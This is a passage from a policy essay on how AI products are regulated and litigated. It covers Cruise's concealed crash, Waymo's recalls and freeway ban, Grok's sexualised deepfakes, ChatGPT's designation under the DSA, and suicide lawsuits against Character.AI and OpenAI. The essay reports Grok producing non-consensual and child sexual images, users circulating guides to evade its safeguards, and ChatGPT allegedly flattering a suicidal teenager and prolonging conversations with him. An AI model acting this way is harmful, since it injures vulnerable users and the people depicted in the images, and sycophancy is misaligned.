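The commission charged $7,500 for each of the 15 days, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to Local News Matters. The federal fine was part of an agreement to defer prosecution for three years while Cruise carried out a safety compliance programme (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

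The three penalties total about $2.1 million. GM spent $1.7 billion on Cruise in 2024, according to IoT World Today, so the fines equaled about eleven hours of spending at that rate. Even a company certain to be caught might have accepted fines of that size to hide a crash that threatened its permit.

Losing the permit was far more expensive. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees, Fortune (2024) reported. GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025 but cut its spending after the crash, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM (2025) reported that the decision led to a $500 million charge.

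It is unclear how much of this was due to the suspension. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the permit. GM had also put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024). A richer or more patient owner might have kept going. But Cruise spent the year after the crash off the road while Waymo gained passengers, which made the market harder to re-enter. Even if the suspension accounted for only a tenth of the $500 million charge, it cost GM more than twenty times as much as the fines.

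When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, it cited the car's behaviour as well as the missing information, so another company might conclude that Cruise would have lost its permit even if it had reported the crash honestly. Severe penalties for bad crashes give companies a reason to hide them unless the penalty for hiding them is clearly harsher. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that candour would have helped, but the DMV never said what it would have done if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning.

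NHTSA's order might have been more useful than its fine. It required Cruise to report every 90 days on its cars' mileage, software changes, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise also reviewed its old crash reports and found four others that needed more detail about what its software had done. But GM closed the service eleven weeks after NHTSA signed the order, before anyone could see whether the new reports made a difference.

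### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that the company compared its crashes with those of human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

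Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by the miles its cars have driven. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates. It then adjusts this rate for the busier streets its cars use and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a good reason to check it. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters, but probably not enough to overturn the result. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, Waymo's rate of 18 crashes for every 100 by human drivers would become 18 for every 67 without the adjustment, which is still a 73% reduction. Because NHTSA publishes the crash reports, outsiders can recount Waymo's crashes, but they depend on the company for its mileage.

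A more serious criticism is that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. That average is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing all driving with Waymo's, but a passenger who would otherwise take an Uber needs a comparison with a sober driver in a fairly new car. Waymo's advantage over that driver is probably smaller.

The miles are also too few to support strong conclusions about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would result in about three deaths. One or two more or fewer fatal crashes would greatly change the comparison. The average also doesn't show how well the cars drive on freeways, because Waymo expanded onto them only in late 2025 and most of its miles were on city streets.

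Even so, this evidence is much better than the evidence for any of the social media reforms. It measures harm directly and allows a comparison with human drivers. Its main limitation is that it counts only crashes.

### Four recalls and a freeway bar

Robotaxis can endanger people without injuring anyone. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

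The pattern was similar when Waymo's cars drove into active freeway construction zones in California on 18 May 2026. The company paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled its software, describing more than a dozen such incidents. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed the rides.

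On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human on any California freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that earlier restrictions and corrective measures had not solved the problem.

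Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, but it stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, where the DMV has no authority. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police officers' hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

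A recall shows that a company has changed its software, but it can take a year of further incidents to find out that the change was inadequate. The DMV's freeway ban is stronger because it stays until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The DMV also acted quickly, six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101, while the European Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act took a median of 23 months to bind a company to change anything. A lawsuit could not have achieved this because nobody had been hurt, so there was nobody to bring one.

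The order left city streets open, where most of the evidence of Waymo's safety comes from. This weakens the objection that, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, the order sends passengers back to a more dangerous alternative. The objection would be strong against suspending the whole service. Average safety figures can also hide a risk that falls on a few people. A car that rarely hits anyone but sometimes drives into a work zone may be safer for its passengers and more dangerous for road crews.

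The federal government is moving in the same direction, though more slowly. In July the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency plans repeatable tests of how automated cars behave and measures to track their safety afterwards, according to its entry in the regulatory agenda of the White House budget office (OMB).

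### A ticket for a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because a ticket for a moving violation goes to the driver, and the car had no driver.

AB 1777, a 2024 state law, closed this gap from July 2026. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The rules that carry out the law also let emergency officials order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores such an order risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

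Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine of its own, though a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean nothing to Waymo. The notice is more useful as a record. A human driver who makes an illegal turn may never do it again, whereas one software error can recur in thousands of cars, so the DMV needs to know how often it happens. It could divide each company's notices by its mileage and restrict the permit if the rate rises. The figures would miss every violation that no officer saw and would depend partly on how willing local police are to stop a robotaxi. But they would cover conduct that crash statistics leave out, such as passing a stopped school bus.

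### Why the cause is easier to find

Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise crash in close detail because they knew the street corner where it happened, and the car's cameras and other sensors had recorded what it detected and how it moved. Cruise had both developed and deployed the software, so it could not blame a customer's settings the way Workday does. Nobody doubted that the woman was injured. Police forces have also recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, which gives Waymo's critics and defenders a common baseline for judging whether robotaxis are dangerous in general.

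Chatbots usually have only one of these advantages, the logs. Conversations are private, and any harm may appear weeks later in someone who also had other troubles. Nobody records how often advice from a friend ends badly, so there is no human rate to compare a chatbot's with.

Even in the Cruise case, it was not entirely clear what caused the woman's injuries. The Nissan hit her, then the Cruise car ran over her and dragged her. A court dividing the damages would have had to estimate how much each event contributed. To question the car's safety, the DMV only had to find that the dragging "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Permits therefore shift the burden of proof and also lower the standard for proving causation.

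Some of the advantages may also fade. In 2025 Uber began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, which puts a second company between the passenger and the driver. If Waymo's software ends up in privately owned cars, an owner who fails to clean a sensor could share the blame for a crash, and so could the carmaker.

### What other AI products could be made to provide

Logs are the easiest feature to copy. A law could require any company that runs a chatbot or an agent on its own servers to record what the user asked, what the system did and which version of the model was running. For an agent that spends money or changes files, this record would serve much the same purpose as a car's sensor data. For a chatbot it would be more intrusive, because people tell chatbots things they would not reveal on a public street. A short retention period, with a duty to preserve the record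 once someone reports harm, would reduce the intrusion. The Cruise case also shows that a regulator needs the right to obtain the original log, since a company's summary may omit the worst part of an incident, as Cruise's did when its car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

Legislators can also require a single company to answer to the regulator, as the permit holder does in California. That company could still recover money from its suppliers, but the victim and the regulator would not have to work out each company's share of the responsibility first. This works only for a model the company still controls, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

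An AI agent has no physical location as a robotaxi does, but it could carry an identifier showing banks and websites which company operates it. If the agent placed thousands of fraudulent orders, a bank would know whom to call. A criminal could easily remove the identifier, so it would help mainly with failures by companies that are trying to comply.

A prescribed report can be adapted to AI just as easily. NHTSA's form expressly required a description of what happened after the crash, which made Cruise's omission easy to prove. An incident report for an AI model could require the same for the hours after a failure.

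Measuring a human baseline takes more planning. Hospitals could measure how often radiologists miss a cancer, and employers could test how often recruiters reject qualified applicants, before they hand either job to software. If they wait until software has replaced most of these people, too few may be left to measure. For companion chatbots, a regulator would first have to decide which human relationship to compare them with.

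No law can make a wrongful rejection by hiring software as visible as a person lying under a car, though.

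## Grok and ChatGPT under laws written for platforms

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, a user could reply to a photo of a real person with a short request, and Grok would publicly post an altered version underneath. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how ordinary photos of women, celebrities and politicians became sexualised images this way. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok also undressed children in images, some of which showed them in sexual poses or suffering violence.

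### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group checked a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, each representing about 230 in the full set. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true number of such images could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

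The group's definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. It counted people in underwear or swimwear, and it could not see the original photos or the requests, so it could not tell who had consented. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition. The New York Times separately estimated a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which is more than two a second.

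*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) on 7 January. Two days later, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing for anyone on X. But *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reported that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website in June, and that guides to getting around the limits were circulating openly.

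Outsiders could estimate the scale only because Grok posted its images on a public network. They cannot count the images people make privately in the Grok app.

### One owner for the model and the network

It was unusually easy to attribute the images to Grok because the photo, the request and Grok's reply often appeared in the same thread. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so one owner controlled the model, the feature that let people use it on strangers' photos, and the network that spread the results. Unlike Workday, which can blame the employers that configure its software, xAI had no business customer to hold responsible.

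Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single company in a typical AI supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works. But Grok's developer could watch people use the model on X in real time.

The only other party was the user who typed the request. In early January, Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had designed prompts to get around Grok's safeguards and produce child sexual abuse material. This appears to be the first lawsuit by an AI company against a user over content its own system generated, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). xAI is also defending itself in several courts, including London's High Court, against claims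 that it is responsible as the developer.

The user and the developer can both be responsible. Someone who works hard to defeat a safeguard deserves more of the blame than someone who types a few words into a reply box. But people skilled at defeating safeguards cannot have made all of the millions of images produced in under two weeks, so the product's design is the better explanation for that volume.

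### Who acted, and how fast

| Who acted | First formal step in 2026 | Power used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | 10 January | Blocking Grok | All restored access by 1 February, after assurances about safeguards |
| Ofcom, Britain | 12 January | Investigation of X under the Online Safety Act | Investigation still open in October |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | State investigation | Letter two days later demanding that xAI stop |
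| Private plaintiffs | 15 January | Lawsuits against xAI | Several cases pending in July |
| European Commission | 26 January | DSA investigation of X | No final decision by early December |
| Paris prosecutors | January | Criminal investigation, already open and extended to Grok's deepfakes | Search of X's Paris office on 3 February |

Blocking was fastest because the three governments did not have to finish an investigation first. It was also crude, because it cut people off from everything else Grok does. X announced its main restriction four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its case, so nobody can say which pressure mattered most. No regulator had yet proved anything, so X was evidently responding to the threat of action. The Commission had ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok, but it opened its case only after the restriction.

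Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation nine months later. Its powers are poorly suited to an emergency. It needs a court order to disrupt a service through payment companies or internet providers, and getting one is slow. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a parliamentary committee in *Online Safety Act* that even an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one. Ofcom also has to show that the breach is continuing, so a service can withdraw the offending feature to escape an order and bring it back later. Griffiths suggested a new power to demand temporary changes in urgent cases.

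The Online Safety Act also left a gap because it covered only search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. In February Ofcom said it could investigate how Grok's images spread on X but not how the standalone Grok app created them.

The Commission can order temporary measures and said in January that it might if X made no meaningful changes. Without such measures, at the median pace of its earlier DSA cases, the Commission would not bind X to any changes until about the end of 2027.

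The Paris prosecutors could search for evidence instead of asking the company for it. Le Monde reported that by March they suspected Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. Proof of this would undermine any claim that the safeguards failed by accident.

SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing, Clubic reports. That is nearly four times the DSA fine X received in 2025.

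### A product missing from three risk reports

The DSA requires X to look for serious risks in its service every year, which should have exposed the problem earlier. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built the chatbot into its network. X did discuss child sexual abuse material in the reports. In one, it called this a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. On protecting minors, the reports dealt mostly with users' ages and children's access to X, although a child who has never had an account can still appear in an abusive image.

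The omission exposes a scoping problem, because a company must assess its service and "related systems" but first decides for itself what those include. Auditors and researchers can check the analysis in a report much more easily than they can notice a missing product. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system.

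That reading is convincing for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. It is less obvious for the separate app, which people can use without visiting X. But if X could leave both out of its report, any platform could leave out a risky feature by having a sister company run it.

X's staffing makes the omission look worse. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. In a competent assessment, X would have had to explain how a team that small could supervise that many users.

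The Commission could resolve this part of the case without deciding who was responsible for any particular image. It could ask for the risk assessment that X should have made before letting Grok edit strangers' photos, as it did with TikTok's rewards programme. If X had not made one, that alone would be a breach.

### The ban on nudification tools

The EU also responded to the scandal with a new law, an amendment to its AI Act that took effect in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The ban covers tools designed to make such material, and Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) notes that it also covers AI systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Fines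 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The second part could apply to Grok or any other general image generator. Victims would not have to prove which program made a particular picture, because a regulator could send each generator the same few hundred requests and count how many it fulfilled. Deciding how many failures are compatible with "reasonable" measures is difficult, since a determined user can eventually defeat most safeguards. The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, and the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

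Vergnolle doubts that the new law was necessary and would rather see vigorous enforcement of existing rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* also calls for faster and more consistent enforcement against platforms, with substantial fines. According to Euronews (2026), before the ban the EU treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited it. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

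Vergnolle is right about Grok on X, which the DSA already covered, but the argument fails for websites built only to undress people in photos. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA may not apply to these tools at all. Their operators make the images themselves and don't need a social network to do it.

Regulators still have to enforce a new prohibition against those operators. When the ban began, nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The one that had gone offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but this exception suggests that it will be harder to enforce against companies outside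 the EU, which have less to lose by ignoring it.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. In June one national regulator said the division of work between them was still unsettled, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Victims can also go directly to court without waiting for either.

The Commission is acting against the anonymous operators through companies it can reach. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that, on the day the ban began, the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding the apps. Ofcom plans to take the same approach to foreign websites by cutting off their payments and visitors. The two EU laws work better together than alone, because the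 AI Act makes the tool illegal and the DSA puts pressure on the businesses that lead people to it.

Neither law does much about a teenager who downloads an image model and uses it at home. The AI Act's duties for deployers exclude purely personal use, which leaves that case to each country's criminal law.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Grok came under the DSA through X, which the Commission already supervised. ChatGPT is not part of a social network, so the Commission had to decide what kind of service it was. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI product to face the DSA's strictest duties.

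OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, far above the DSA's threshold, and the figure had reached 159.1 million by the time of the designation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission still took most of a year to designate ChatGPT because the legal category was unclear.

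The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that a written answer is one such format and that the law does not require a list of links. The Commission took a similar view. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

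A search engine must also be an "intermediary service", which is harder to establish. The DSA's intermediaries transmit or store information that somebody else provides, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT hosts information because it stores what users type and the custom chatbots they build. This describes the stored material well, but it covers the answers, which are what most people worry about, only indirectly. OpenAI could raise the point in court, as Amazon and Zalando went to court over their own designations. For now it says it is preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

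From January 2027 OpenAI will have to undergo yearly risk assessments and audits, as X and Meta do. Its advertising library will have to include the advertisements in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began showing in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. Researchers will also gain access to its data, a right AlgorithmWatch already uses to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

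A yearly report suits a social network better than a chatbot like ChatGPT, whose models OpenAI changes often. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the assessments to be "more dynamic" than those of older platforms, with little guidance to draw on. OpenAI will be writing assessments all year if every model update counts as a critical new feature, but if none does, the auditor may examine a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

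### What the label leaves out

The 159.1 million people use ChatGPT's search feature, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. If a voter asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, the DSA's strict duties should cover the answer. They may not cover a long conversation about whom to vote for, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She worries that the designation omits emotional dependency and manipulative design, the kinds of harm at issue in the lawsuits over chatbot conversations.

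Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful. They note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, and argue that the chat feature could count as a "related system" of the search engine. X's risk reports raise the same legal question. OpenAI will find it much harder to leave conversations out of its own assessment if the Commission rules that Grok was a related system of X, but can do the same as X if the Commission lets X's omission pass.

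The AI Act does not close this gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but its guidance mainly covers dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot could therefore fall outside the strictest duties of both laws.

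### Whose content a generated answer is

The Commission could have designated ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. The Next Web argues that this would have benefited OpenAI by implying that the company merely hosts the text its own model generates and deserves a host's protection from liability.

This concern is reasonable but probably overstated. The DSA's protection for hosts applies only to information that a user provides, whatever label the Commission gives the service. A court could therefore protect OpenAI as the host of a custom chatbot that a user uploaded and still treat the chatbot's answers as OpenAI's own. The DSA also does not protect a host for posts by someone acting under its authority or control. Grok's account on X seems to fit that description, so X would have trouble arguing that Grok's pictures are another user's posts.

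The image requests are still a difficult case. The user supplied the photo and the idea, so xAI can argue that nothing would have happened without the request. But Grok generated the naked body that made the picture abusive, and a host that only stores what it receives adds no such content.

João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for a publisher of its own content, and its rules on individual posts assume that someone other than the company wrote each post. If ChatGPT defames someone in a private conversation, there may be no public post to remove, and the model may repeat the claim to the next person who asks.

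Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, nevertheless considers the DSA a better fit than the AI Act. He sees chatbots as the next stage after search engines and social media, since all three determine what information people see. In his view, the AI Act focuses on measurable risks and neglects whether the public can trust the companies that supply its information.

Abiri's argument works well for the DSA's risk assessments, which examine a service's design and do not depend on who wrote the words. The Commission can ask why a chatbot encourages dependence, much as it asks why TikTok's feed keeps recommending sad videos. The argument works badly for liability, because a person harmed by a generated answer needs a rule that treats the answer as the company's own. The DSA creates no such liability, so that person has to rely on national law, such as the rules on defamation, negligence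 or defective products.

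## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

In the United States, families are already suing chatbot companies for negligence and defective products. They have borrowed the strategy that worked for K.G.M. against Meta and Google, suing over how the product works. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. The companies have settled some cases and are fighting the rest.

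### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the character he was most attached to, and took his own life.

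Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it for safety reasons. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model and rehired both men.

In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

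The defendants argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and earlier suits over video games and Dungeons & Dragons had failed for that reason. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. One of her precedents was a Florida court's decision to treat Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a lawsuit alleging that the app distracted a driver, who then hit somebody.

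Some of the alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, are clearly matters of design. Others are harder to classify because, unlike Instagram's notifications, they are part of the chatbot's text. Garcia, for example, complained that characters stuttered, said "uhm" and insisted that they were real people.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. This mattered because Character.AI later filed for bankruptcy. The parties had announced a settlement in January 2026, as part of a wider deal with many families, and Garcia permanently dropped her case on 15 October, three days after the bankruptcy filing. The court docket does not give the settlement's terms. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI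 also had serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. But Shavell's point that a firm cannot pay more than it owns applies to any startup with a popular and dangerous product, so plaintiffs have a strong reason to sue the richer company behind it.

Because the case settled, Conway's ruling remained a preliminary decision by one trial judge. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

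### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT drew him deeper into hopelessness and gave him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

Their case relies on the record of his conversations with ChatGPT. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing interrupted the conversations. According to Courthouse News, they said ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user said.

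The Raines also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety checks on its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google's new Gemini. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm before the launch, replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep them going.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. The company also said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

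The argument based on the terms of use is weak, since a manufacturer normally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use a homework tool without asking their parents. The earlier suicidal thoughts are a much better defence because they bear on causation. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they show that a safeguard existed, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

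In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was further along than most. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the cases has reached a verdict yet.

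### Later suits by families and states

Six adults, or their families, and the family of a 17-year-old filed seven of the twelve cases in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Other lawsuits concern people harmed by someone else who had used ChatGPT. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). His estate is also suing. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to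 Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such cases are harder to prove than the Raines' because the plaintiffs must show how the chatbot affected another person and that the company should have foreseen what that person would do.

States have sued mainly over deception, an approach that worked for New Mexico against Meta and doesn't require them to prove an injury. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite deaths and delusions as examples in their complaints. The states still have to identify specific misleading statements, and a company that publishes long lists of its models' weaknesses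 can cite those lists in reply.

### Product, defect and a safer design

A family that claims a design defect generally has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it had a defect, that a safer design was feasible and that the defect caused the harm.

In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Conway's ruling does not bind California's courts, so the Raines have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. If they fail, they could still win on negligence, as K.G.M. did after Judge Kuhl threw out the product liability claims in California's social media cases in 2023. But a negligence claim requires proof that the company was careless, while strict product liability requires only a defective product.

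Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps plaintiffs because the company has most of the evidence, which is also why the EU's presumption of employment helps workers.

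The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases object to ChatGPT's memory for personal details, humanlike manner, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. People also like several of these features, and a jury could reasonably decide that memory is worth the risk for most users. Flattery is the easiest to condemn, and OpenAI itself withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. But it had released that update after Adam Raine's death, so the withdrawal proves little about the version he used.

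The Raines argue that a safer design was possible because OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have stopped conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That is good evidence that OpenAI could have done it, but it is less certain that doing so would have been safer. A filter strict enough to catch every warning sign would also cut off novelists, nurses and people who need to talk about their despair, some of whom might then talk to nobody. A filter that looks for certain words would also miss many warning signs. Sewell Setzer's last messages did not mention suicide, and only software that took account of his earlier ones could have recognised the danger. Passing a conversation to a trained person, or alerting a parent, may be better than ending it.

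### What chat logs prove

K.G.M. could describe how Instagram affected her, but nobody could easily reconstruct what she had seen over years of scrolling. A chat log, by contrast, records both sides of every conversation with timestamps. Lawyers can compare it with school records or a doctor's notes to see whether the user's condition worsened before or after the chatbot's tone changed. The company's safety flags also show what its software detected and when, which is evidence of what the company could have known.

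Chat logs can mislead when people select from them. Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that "eudaimonia" (Greek for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows what the conversations dwelt on, but to judge its importance, a jury would also need to know who introduced the idea and how Mathias's own thinking changed.

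People who never used the chatbot also need a court's help to get chat logs. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked and give his chats to lawyers for the former girlfriend he had allegedly harassed, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

### Why causation stays hard

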